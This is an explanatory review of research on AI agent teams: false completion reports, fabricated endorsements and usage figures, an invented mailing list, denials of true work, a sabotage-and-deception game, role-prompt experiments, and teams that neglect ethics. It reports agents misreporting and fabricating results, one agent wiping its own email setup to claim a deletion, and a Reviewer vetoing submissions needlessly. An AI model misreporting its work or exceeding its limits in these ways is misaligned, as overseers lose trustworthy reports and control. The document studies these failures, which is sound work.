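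Claude 3.7 Sonnet overreported in that project too, claiming to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots though it had run no tests and had no robot. In the later contest to complete games, it recognized that it was making no progress, but Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong when it had not matched a single piece. Games give constant feedback, so a lack of feedback can't explain Opus 4.1's claim, although the agent may have misread the screen.

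Researchers outside the Village have compared agents' reports with system state, meaning the actual files, mailboxes and running programs on a computer. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Twenty researchers then spent two weeks testing the agents, often by trying to make them misbehave.

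One researcher told an agent a secret, a fictional password, and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. The agent, also called Ash but unconnected with HurumoAI, had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher had twice approved a more drastic solution, Ash wiped its local email setup and claimed that it had deleted the secret. Its owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. Ash had only cut off its own access to the mail, and the owner had to reinstall the email setup by hand.

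Ash carried out the action it reported, so a log of its commands would have supported its claim. Only someone who opened the provider's mailbox could tell that the claim was false. Checking an agent's claim that it finished a task can require looking at the result as well as the agent's actions.

Some other reports were closer to the truth. When a researcher objected to being named in Ash's public post, Ash removed the names from its memory files and assured him that "the record is gone". But its current session still contained the full conversation, and Ash showed in another chat that it knew who he was. Another agent, Jarvis, returned six emails when asked to list all those from a twelve-hour window. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, it returned 18 email conversations.

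An agent can also claim to have changed its own behavior. A teammate warned Mira, another of the six, about a researcher who kept asking for access to files. Mira announced that it had learned its lesson and would stop complying, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry for this policy in its memory files. Without one, the policy had no obvious way to carry over to a later session.

Shapira and colleagues write that agents "frequently report having accomplished goals that they have not actually achieved", but they were looking for counterexamples and did not try to estimate rates. Estimating a rate requires tasks whose true outcome is known in advance. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests 11 agents on 200 tasks of this kind. The researchers break or remove tools, or ask for things that an agent can only partly deliver, such as a file that isn't available for download.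 If an agent then reports having read that file, they know the report is false without having to reconstruct the agent's work.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

In autumn 2025 the Village team asked its agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, sending separate, explicit rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich suspects the response was automated, in which case perhaps nobody at Heifer had looked at the tool.

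Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and inferred from this that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The agents then recorded the supposed endorsement in memory as something to include in all future outreach.

The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Tekofsky found Sonnet 4.5 writing that Heifer considered the tool valuable, and later that Heifer had tested its loading speed, although o3 had run that test. In another email, Sonnet 4.5 credited the testing to a senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and claimed that the agents were bringing one or two more charities on board. By the end of the campaign, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility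 of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

Opus 4.1's error was the least excusable, because it had read its own rejection correctly. Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's references to social proof, with nothing to reconcile them. Over tens of emails, it still came to describe the tool as validated by Heifer and in use around the world.

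Some of the roughly 300 emails that the Claude agents attempted were addressed to journalists and podcast hosts and promoted a puzzle game, which the agents built for their next goal. No agent started this campaign with a misleading message to the others, which makes it a useful comparison. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start, claiming to have followed one channel "for years". The other Claude agents stayed accurate for about five to ten emails. Then Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the game as a warm-up exercise, Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organizations had deployed it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials and usage figures.

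A misunderstanding passed between agents can therefore explain how the Heifer claim began, but not the general tendency to embellish. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up its figures, its reasoning consisted of a short note, "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which reads like an item in a template for promotional emails. An agent following such a template may invent growth figures when it has none.

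Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all of them truthful. GPT-5 also sent seven, but it made up endorsements, as the Claude agents did. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been more honest, but most of the Claude agents also sent truthful emails before they began making things up, and seven emails may be too few for that change to appear.

Most of the 300 emails contained false statements, and only a few dozen reached a human. The emails were real, and an observer could point to them as proof that the agents had taken on outreach. But the agents falsely claimed that the outreach had produced a partnership with a large charity. A teammate who believed this claim would have thought the outreach was going well and had little reason to try another approach.

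### How a false claim lasts

Agents often build on a false report instead of correcting it, which increases the harm. This can begin with a placeholder. Tekofsky describes how o3, asked to make a Twitter account, got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. A placeholder is harmless as long as the agent remembers that it made the data up. Tekofsky suspected that o3 forgot this when it compressed its memory. Her team found that o3 invented data and then forgot it was fake far more than the other Village models did, though she gives no figures.

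When an agent summarizes its memory file, it can drop the doubts recorded there, so that "Made-up handle, replace later" becomes just the handle. Kozobarich observes that agents often catch such mistakes within a session, because they can compare what they remember with the log of their actions. After enough summaries, they have only the conclusion. An entry such as "I verified before reporting" then looks like evidence, although the agent no longer knows what it verified or how.

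At the next session the agent reads the entry as part of its own past. Rock-Torcivia reports the same problem at HurumoAI, where an agent's fabrications stayed in its memory permanently and the agent later recalled them as true. This limits what Ratliff could achieve by asking Ash to tell him only about real things, because an agent that remembers a 40% improvement will count it as real.

Other agents can then adopt the claim and make it harder to remove. In June 2025, while the Village was preparing its live story event, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, but Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". An agent searching the shared drive could now find a file with the right name and might conclude that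 someone had lost the contents.

All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) for files that weren't there. Several humans repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the Village help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 later added some local media outlets. Adam finally wrote to the agents that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

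Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to this, when the agents ran for only two hours a day. Two days before the event, Claude Opus 4 opened the actual signup form and found eight real responses that the agents had not noticed.

*Season 2 Recap* does not explain why o3 invented the list, and nobody has shown that it began as a placeholder. The later steps of the episode are better documented, since Sonnet's empty file, the false memory entries and the four-day search all left records.

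Kozobarich describes a Village incident in which agents hallucinated a document, searched for it, and took it as gaslighting when humans told them it didn't exist. The agents resisted correction partly because they mistook records of their own search for evidence that the document existed. The logs showed only that they had searched for it and discussed whether it was real. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that this was a formative moment, when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

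Agreement between agents seems to have a similar effect. Kozobarich also describes an experiment on the "Mandela effect", false memories that many people share. Agents joined group discussions where other agents presented persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and they later adopted the falsehoods as memories. This is closer to a controlled test of the last step than anything in the Village, where nobody can rerun the search for the mailing list without o3's teammates.

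Agents can agree for bad reasons even when they are right. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email. To confirm their judgment, they asked the owner on Discord, but an impostor would have controlled that account if the warning were true. One agent praised the "good redundancy" of having reached the same conclusion. Shapira and colleagues point out that both relied on the same flawed evidence. When four agents all confirm a piece of work, an observer still has to check how many of them looked at it.

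False excuses can spread this way as easily as false successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its memory, which led it to expect its next misclick to be a software fault too. Its complaints then made other agents doubt their own computers.

### Whether the agents meant to deceive

Many of these reports made the agent that wrote them look good, which raises the question of whether the agents were lying. One sign would be a stated intention to lie in the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that her team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had not noticed a single clear case of an agent stating such an intention and then lying.

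The team later reviewed 109,000 summaries of chains of thought for signs of intentional deception. Tekofsky reports that it found only 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so, such as by giving a fake web address or reporting an action it had never taken. This systematic review supersedes the November statement, which was about what the team had happened to notice.

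The 64 cases amount to about one in 1,700 summaries. The rate per completion claim could be much higher, because an agent in the Village reasons before every click, and most clicks give it no opportunity to report anything. Tekofsky also doesn't explain how the team identified the 64 cases or how many it might have missed.

If an agent's reasoning states that it has no link and will make one up, and it then posts the link, that is good evidence that it did not simply misremember. But it may not have meant to deceive anyone. o3 wrote in its memory that it was creating "synthetic" data because it couldn't find the real data. A programmer might also create synthetic data to test a web page. This becomes deception if the agent presents the data as real while knowing they aren't, and o3 may no longer have known that its data were made up.

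An observer can conclude much less when a summary mentions no such intention, because a summary is shorter than the reasoning it describes and the reasoning itself may be incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) shows that a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its conclusion, even on realistic prompts without deliberate bias. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek R1 hints about the answers to questions. It acknowledged 94.6% of the strong harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, which shows that these hints still affected it.

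Claude 3.7 Sonnet's note about growth figures is hard to interpret because it shows neither an intention to deceive nor any sign that the agent believed the figures. Tekofsky suggests that Opus 4.1 was engaged in "doublethink", holding two contradictory beliefs about Heifer without noticing the conflict. Its memory file fits that explanation, but the agent may instead have noticed the conflict and not mentioned it.

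The Claude agents mostly exaggerated their work, which gives some reason to suspect that they meant to mislead, since merely careless agents should underreport about as often as they exaggerate. But a model could also acquire a habit of reporting success without planning to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to err the other way, giving up and blaming software faults for its own misclicks, although blaming the software was also a way of excusing itself.

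Agents have also had trouble deceiving one another when the rules required it. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which saboteurs had to slip references to eggs into the code. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 deceived the rest of the group, each on its second try. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. These results make it less likely that the false reports of 2025 were carefully plotted. However, falsely claiming to have sent an email takes far less skill than hiding sabotage from teammates who are looking for it.

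An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a competition to detect lies by language models, warns that in long tasks models may deceive by omission or distorted reporting, which is harder to label and detect. Jarvis's list of six emails fits this pattern of omission, whether or not Jarvis had anything like an intention to deceive.

Preventing false reports requires knowing whether the agent meant to deceive, even though checking whether the work exists does not. If agents lose track of what they made up, requiring a permanent label on every placeholder should help. An agent that intends to pass off invented work as real would have no reason to apply the label.

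### When the work was done and an agent denied it

Observers and agents who have seen enough false reports of completion may start to disbelieve true ones. The clearest case in the Village involved Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when the agents' goal was to start blogs on Substack and join the conversation there. Opus 4.5 had published a post about the team's debugging, and a reader asked in a comment whether its training to follow instructions made it too gullible for long projects. On the morning of November 27, Opus 4.5 replied and mentioned it in an update to the group chat.

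Twelve minutes after that update, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer the reader's question. It said it had mentioned the question earlier and believed it was on its own blog, apparently confusing itself with Opus 4.5. The Claude agents often had trouble telling each other apart, since their names are similar and an agent knows what it has done only from its prompt and memory file. Sonnet 4.5 searched all four of its posts and did not find the comment. It then told the group that it had discovered the fourth false completion of the day, saying that Opus 4.5 had reported answering a comment that did not appear to exist.

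Sonnet 4.5 had looked at the wrong blog. Within minutes, Opus 4.5 noticed that the comment would have been on its own post. But it had already begun to suspect that it had hallucinated its reply, so it went to check rather than point out the mistake. Substack showed an icon with a "1" beside the comment. When Opus 4.5 clicked the icon, an empty form for writing a new reply opened. Opus 4.5 took the empty form as proof that it had never replied, told the other agents that it had confirmed a hallucination, and posted a second reply.

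Opus 4.5 saw both replies only when it opened the main page of the post. It then wrote a new blog post about gullibility that still said it had hallucinated answering the comment, but added that an earlier version of itself had replied 34 minutes before. Another reader pointed out that it had not hallucinated anything. At about noon, Opus 4.5 told the group that its original claim had been true.

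Opus 4.5 was right to try to verify the denial, but it misread the page. Finding a single reply would have settled that Opus 4.5 had done the work, whereas an unsuccessful search proves something only if the agent searched the right place and understood what it saw there. Sonnet 4.5 searched the wrong blog, and Opus 4.5 searched the right one but looked at a form that could not have shown the reply.

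The mistake caused little harm beyond a duplicate comment and a confused blog post. A team that accepted such a denial about a payment or a mass email would send it twice. Agents already repeat work because they forget having done it. Opus 4.5 had left second replies to several other comments that same morning. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* kept answering emails it had already answered, until Shapira and colleagues restricted it to unread messages. At HurumoAI, the agents would assign tasks to a human intern and forget having done so. One of them fired her by voicemail and then contacted her on Slack as if she still worked there.

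A confident denial can also make a group of agents lose confidence in an accurate log. During the sabotage game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in a routine update that it was a saboteur that day. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed, and Sonnet 4.5 denied it. Kozobarich recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped messages, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents could not find the message and began to doubt the evidence. The agent that had first spotted the confession apologized for spreading unverified information. Sonnet 4.5's denial may have been good play rather than confusion, since a saboteur had every reason to deny its role.

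In the same game, the agents voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. A Village administrator told them the next day that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand. One of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

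## Roles assigned by prompt and the work that results

Roles assigned by prompt are easier to study than the roles agents in the AI Village chose for themselves, because an experimenter can delete the prompts and leave most of the team's set-up alone. Comparing the team with and without the prompts can show whether an assigned role changes what an agent does. Experimenters need to measure separately whether the change helps, because agents can divide the work as the designer wanted and still get worse results.

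### One model in three positions

Yang and colleagues made this comparison with teams of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, using copies of the same model for all three roles in each team. They tested three open-weight models, gemma-4, gpt-oss and Llama-3.3, on competition mathematics from the Omni-MATH benchmark. They also tested the gemma-4 and gpt-oss teams on college science problems from SciBench.

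A team gets up to six cycles per problem. In each cycle the Planner writes first, then the Executor, then the Reviewer. If the Reviewer approves the current answer, the software submits it to an evaluator, a copy of gpt-oss that has access to the correct solution. A correct answer ends the run. After a wrong answer, the evaluator returns its verdict with a hint, and all three agents can read both in the next cycle. If the Reviewer does not approve the answer, it isn't submitted, and the agents continue without outside information.

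When the agents have roles, the Planner's prompt contains instructions to break the problem down and not to calculate or state a final answer. Without roles, all three agents get the same prompt, which begins "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem." They keep their order, shared history and call budget, and the third agent still decides when to submit.

To see whether the agents divided the work, Yang and colleagues measured how often a team's first cycle ended in functional collapse, with all three agents giving final answers. On Omni-MATH they found:

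| Model | Functional collapse with roles | Functional collapse without roles | First answer correct with roles | First answer correct without roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 0.000 | 0.974 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| gpt-oss | 0.120 | 0.883 | 0.713 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.308 | 0.316 |

For teams without roles, the collapse figures come from a variant that let teams see the evaluator's feedback, and the accuracy figures come from one that withheld it. But the two variants are identical until a team gets its first verdict.

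The role prompts clearly changed what the agents did, but mainly for the Planner, which stated an answer in at most 18% of first cycles with roles and at least 89% without them. The Executor stated an answer in at least 90% of first cycles either way, and the Reviewer often repeated one even when it had a role. The division of labor therefore depended largely on the Planner obeying one rule, not to answer.

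The collapse figures without roles are inflated because the role-free prompt ends by asking every agent for its current best answer, so agents that give one are following instructions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claim on the size of the change. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on stated answers. Without roles, the gemma-4 and Llama-3.3 Planners wrote out full solutions, and the Executors repeated that work. The numbers in the Planners' and Executors' messages overlapped far more than they did with roles.

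The collapse rates with roles also depend on how strictly one defines an answer. If any "therefore" or "= number" counts as an answer, the rates with roles rise to between 33% and 89%, since a Planner may write either when it restates the problem. Even under this looser definition, every model collapsed more often without roles.

This duplication did not make the first answers worse. Without roles, accuracy was the same for gemma-4, nearly the same for Llama-3.3 and five percentage points higher for gpt-oss. One model plays all three parts, so the Planner has no expertise that the Executor lacks. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss may benefit from extra attempts because its answers vary from one derivation to the next, but they did not test this.

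### The Reviewer's veto

The role prompts mattered much more after a wrong first answer, and they made the results worse. On Omni-MATH, gemma-4 teams with roles later solved 22.2% of the problems they first got wrong, while teams without roles solved 60.9% of theirs. As a result, final accuracy was lower with roles (84.6%) than without (92.1%). Teams without roles corrected wrong first answers more often in all five combinations of model and benchmark.

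The submission logs suggest that teams with roles corrected fewer mistakes because the Reviewer rarely let them submit an answer for feedback. This is a simpler explanation than three solvers being better at finding mistakes than a planner, a solver and a critic. On problems where the first answer was wrong, gemma-4 teams with roles submitted 1.27 times on average, compared with 3.20 times for teams without roles. In 84 of these 316 runs, the team with roles never submitted, so the software graded its answer only once, at the end, when the team could no longer use feedback.

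The Reviewer's instructions account for only some of this caution. One clause forbids it to approve an answer immediately after a failed verdict, but that clause covers just 19% of gemma-4's refusals. In later cycles, when it was free to approve, the Reviewer still refused 75% of the time, while the third agent in the role-free team refused 4% of the time. Llama-3.3's Reviewer was even stricter, and its team never submitted an answer in 205 of 276 such runs. Yang and colleagues think that an agent told to criticize will look for flaws. If so, the Reviewer hurt the team's results by performing its role faithfully.

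The researchers tested the Reviewer's effect more directly by keeping every role prompt word for word but submitting the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. In this separate run, on 400 of the problems, gemma-4's recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The team without roles had recovered from 54.9% of its wrong first answers on the same 400 problems. Of the 70 problems that both teams first missed, each team recovered seven that the other did not.

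This is good evidence that the veto caused much of the damage, but it comes from a single run with one model on one benchmark. The researchers added that run after the main experiment and had not originally planned it. It does not show that teams with and without roles use feedback equally well.

A further analysis addresses that point by cutting off each role-free run once it had received as many verdicts as the team with roles. The difference in recovery then shrank to 0.9 percentage points in favor of roles, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points against them to 3.3 points in favor. However, a team with only one failed verdict has had no chance to recover, so 141 of gemma-4's 236 pairs were automatic ties. Correcting a fault in the scoring software increases the advantage of roles to a statistically significant 2.9 points. Roles may therefore have helped teams use each verdict slightly better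 while greatly reducing the number of verdicts they received.

Yang and colleagues also show how easily a researcher could have reached the opposite conclusion. The evaluator's hints normally reach the agents through a slot in their role prompts, so deleting those prompts also deletes the hints. Without this feedback, gemma-4's role-free team recovered from only 5.1% of its wrong answers, and in 84.5% of its failed runs it never changed its answer. The team with roles recovered from 22.2%, and a researcher who compared the two would have credited the roles with an improvement that came from the feedback.

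The evaluator in this experiment checks submissions against the correct answer and doesn't penalize teams for submitting, which favors whichever team submits most often. A strict Reviewer would be more useful where a bad submission does harm, such as when a team emails donors and can't take back a sent message.

### Taking the answer field away

Yang and colleagues enforced all three roles through message formats. The Planner's form had no answer field, the Executor received the completed plan but not the Planner's original text, and the Reviewer could accept, reject or criticize an answer but not write one. The software rejected any output that broke the format and prompted the agent to try again.

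The form now kept the Planner from stating a final answer but not from calculating, so the Planner could still work through the whole problem in its plan. A judge model read a sample of first cycles and found no real division of labor in 7% to 19% of them, depending on the model. The researchers had expected enforcement to stop the Planner from calculating. When it didn't, they reported that this objective had failed and changed the measure to whether the Planner wrote an answer.

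The judge's verdict is not decisive evidence, because the judge could infer from the messages which kind of team it was reading about. But the verdict makes sense given the format. When a designer stops an agent from submitting work, the agent can still do that work, and it may use its share of the budget on another agent's job.

Enforcement also made the Reviewer approve answers more often. Llama-3.3, whose Reviewer had been the strictest, recovered from 13.9% of its wrong answers, up from 1.4%. But 8.0% of runs with gemma-4, 9.9% with gpt-oss and 17.0% with Llama-3.3 never finished, because an agent kept breaking the format until it ran out of retries. When the researchers counted these runs as failures, as they had decided in advance, enforcement lowered gemma-4's accuracy by about two percentage points and made no significant difference for the other two models. Excluding the unfinished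 runs would have made enforcement look helpful for all three.

Some apparent breaches of role were actually messages cut off by a length limit. The software had treated these truncated messages as a Planner or Reviewer overstepping its role. The researchers stopped an early version of the experiment after 121 runs because such messages accounted for 74% of the rejections.

On the same Omni-MATH problems, a single gemma-4 agent, with no work to divide, was right 86.9% of the time, against 84.6% for the team with roles. It also used fewer than half as many model calls. For gpt-oss, the single agent and the team with roles did not differ significantly. The single-agent runs came from an earlier data set, so this comparison is looser than the others, but it suggests that a team of identical agents has little reason to specialize on Omni-MATH problems.

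### Assigned teams and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. Every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams. Others received a list of teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third version of the prompt, one agent was named CEO and the rest were told to take assignments from it.

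Anthropic found that the choice of prompt "did not make much difference". All three versions produced bad games, which were hard to learn, had baffling interfaces and ran at speeds that didn't suit humans. This limits the finding, because a modest benefit from assigned roles could easily be missed when every game is bad. Anthropic also averaged its measures of coordination over the three prompts, so its figures don't show whether the play testers tested anything or anyone followed the CEO.

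The choice of model made a much clearer difference. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and worked on one another's files.

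The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had a kind of division of labor because they kept to separate files, and the role prompts apparently contributed little to it. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with identical prompts looked for security flaws and came to specialize in different types.

Identical agents don't always diverge so clearly. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model. A role prompt can therefore have a large effect at the start of a short task, when little else distinguishes the agents, as it did with Yang and colleagues' Planner. Over a 12-hour project, each agent also builds up its own files and history, which may come to matter more than its role prompt, although Anthropic did not test this explanation.

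Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives a closer view of an agent with a senior title. In this experiment, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly by giving customers discounts and free items whenever they asked. Anthropic then added a CEO agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. Seymour Cash could set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

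An agent assigned the role of CEO told Claudius, the agent running a shop from a small fridge, to "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." After the CEO arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. The CEO refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its CEO.

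Yang and colleagues' Reviewer and Seymour Cash both had the power to refuse, but the gemma-4 Reviewer refused three-quarters of the time when it was free to choose, while Seymour Cash agreed to about eight requests in nine. A title evidently doesn't determine how an agent will use the authority it carries. Anthropic suspects that the shop's agents were lenient because their training had made them eager to help. It also points out that Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign an employee's proposed contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until another employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts.

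Claudius and its CEO also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". More forceful prompting eventually stopped this, so the wording of a role prompt did affect the CEO's behavior somewhat.

A third agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom merchandise, such as T-shirts and stress balls, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear separation of roles, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Besides a title, Clothius had its own design tools and product range. Its work was also easy to check, because this only required confirming that the merchandise existed.

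Project Vend was not a controlled experiment, because Anthropic also moved the shop to newer models and gave Claudius better tools during the same phase. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before replying to customers. The drop in discounts therefore shows only that Claudius behaved differently after it got a manager. The eight-to-one approval rate is stronger evidence about the CEO because it comes from the CEO's own decisions.

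### When the role conflicts with the facts or the partner

Some roles require an agent to argue for a position. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system that rates political statements by having three models write about each one. A critical advocate looks for weaknesses, a balanced advocate takes no side, and a charitable advocate looks for what is reasonable in the statement. All three see a fact-check first. Another model, Mistral Large, then reads each text and decides which of the three stances it takes, without relying on the text's vocabulary.

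With the original prompts, the balanced advocate kept its stance in 89% of texts and the critical advocate in 80%. The charitable advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 10%, below the 33% expected by chance. Many of its other texts argued against the statement it was supposed to interpret kindly.

The same prompt also told Claude that the fact-check always took priority over its role, so Claude had conflicting instructions whenever the fact-check contradicted a statement. Dietrich therefore wrote a new prompt that asked the advocate to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even in contradicted statements. With this prompt, Claude stayed charitable in all 44 texts where it had rated the statement as factually sound or plausible, in about half of those where it had given a neutral rating, and in none of the 71 where it had rated the statement as distorted.

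Dietrich takes this as evidence of a floor below which no prompt can sustain the charitable role. He compared only two main versions of the prompt, which is too few to support that claim. The rating and the text also come from the same model in the same run. Both may reflect a single judgment about the statement, in which case the rating doesn't explain why the agent dropped its role.

A model's knowledge can also lead it to depart from its assigned role. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the critical advocate, had to criticize the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants, a claim that mainstream economic research supports. In two of five runs, it defended the claim instead.

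The choice of model mattered here too. When Dietrich tried both models as the charitable advocate, Mistral Large kept the role in 67% of texts and Claude in 39%. When Mistral failed, it tended to become neutral, whereas Claude switched to the opposing side. But Mistral also classified the texts, including its own, and it may recognize its own way of being charitable more readily than Claude's.

An advocate that refuses to defend a false statement may be behaving well, but the system no longer matches its designer's diagram. Readers may think they are getting three perspectives when two of the three texts are critical, and they could not learn this from the job titles in the report.

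Agents can also abandon their assigned roles and mirror their conversation partners, which Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) call echoing. A purchasing agent that echoed a seller, for example, would start to promote the product it was supposed to bargain over. In the more than 2,500 conversations between agents studied in *Echoing*, models from all the major providers echoed, at rates of up to 70% depending on the model and the subject. Advanced reasoning models did so in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort did not reduce the rate.

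The problem appeared after seven or more turns by the agents, so a test that checks an agent's role only in its first few messages could miss it. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a human user normally keeps a conversation grounded, and that nothing does so when two agents talk to each other. Requiring structured responses at selected points reduced echoing to 9%. Yang and colleagues also found that message formats prevented one kind of lapse better than prose did, though the formats caused many of their runs to fail.

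### Counting broken roles

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes closest to showing how common these failures are across a large collection of agent logs. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure. One type is "disobey role specification", which *LumiMAS* (2025) explains as departing from assigned responsibilities or confusing one role with another.

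This type seems to be rare. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to its own agents' runs and reports a prevalence of 1.5% for disobeyed roles, compared with 11.8% for disobeyed task instructions and 13.2% for actions that contradict the agent's stated reasoning. Such percentages are not very stable. *Maat* (2026) omits them because the figures in the latest revision of the MAST paper differ from those in its earlier drafts.

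A low count would not show that agents keep to their roles, because MAST lists only failures, and a Planner that solves the entire problem correctly may not cause any. The labels can also overlap. An agent that leaves its part of the task to do something else might count as disobeying its role or as derailing the task, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* puts at 7.4%. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by checking every first cycle for functional collapse, including those that led to correct answers.

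Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected developers' closed bug reports from 21 GitHub projects. Of the 944 that were about multi-agent problems, 36 (3.8%) concerned roles. Problems with coordinating agents and running their tasks were far more common, at 22.0%.

Most of the role problems were ordinary software faults rather than agents refusing their assignments. In 30 of the 36 reports, the software failed to assign or evaluate a role properly. In one project, for example, role assignment failed because the system received too few compatibility scores, and the agents could not proceed. The other six reports concerned wrong labels in the records. The framework AutoGen, for instance, stored messages from an agent representing the user as if the assistant had written them. Anyone relying on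 that chat history would have misidentified which agent did what, even though the agents had behaved correctly.

Rehman and colleagues' other categories also include some role problems. One AutoGen user asked why an agent could use tools that belonged to another agent, and a user of the CrewAI framework complained that a manager agent did not seem to delegate anything. Bug reports probably undercount cases where an agent does a teammate's job, because the developer has no reason to file a report if the answer is right.

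### Agents that keep to their roles too closely

The main danger discussed so far is that agents don't do the work their roles describe. Agents can also focus so closely on their own parts of the work that the team overlooks ethics, as Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and the MATS research program, compared teams with single agents on 12 business tasks that put profit in tension with ethical guidelines.

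In ten of the tasks, a consultancy staffed by agents wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US regulators had penalized, such as discriminatory lending by a bank that wanted higher profits. Managers oversaw the work, specialists analyzed particular areas, and interns did narrow jobs such as searching the web. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coding agents built a news recommendation system and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

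With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents were more likely to refuse a job outright, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained after the researchers removed refusals. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

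In the consultancy transcripts, agents with broad responsibilities raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their work without considering ethics. Managers divided each task into smaller ones, and a constraint tended to get lost if nobody wrote it into a smaller task. A single agent working alone was given the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

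Agents busy with their own assignments often ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped writing to them. These colleagues kept their places in the organization but no longer had any influence on the proposal. An observer could not have learned this from the list of roles alone.

Reviewers on the software teams offered little protection either, because they tended to run existing tests and approve changes without checking for conflicts with their own work. In one run, the agent writing the evaluation script chose a strategy that maximized misinformation, because false stories attracted more views. It sought approval from the agent responsible for ranking articles, which had developed a more balanced method itself but approved the proposal without pointing out the contradiction. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make the other agents less careful,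 since each can assume that another agent is responsible for ethics.

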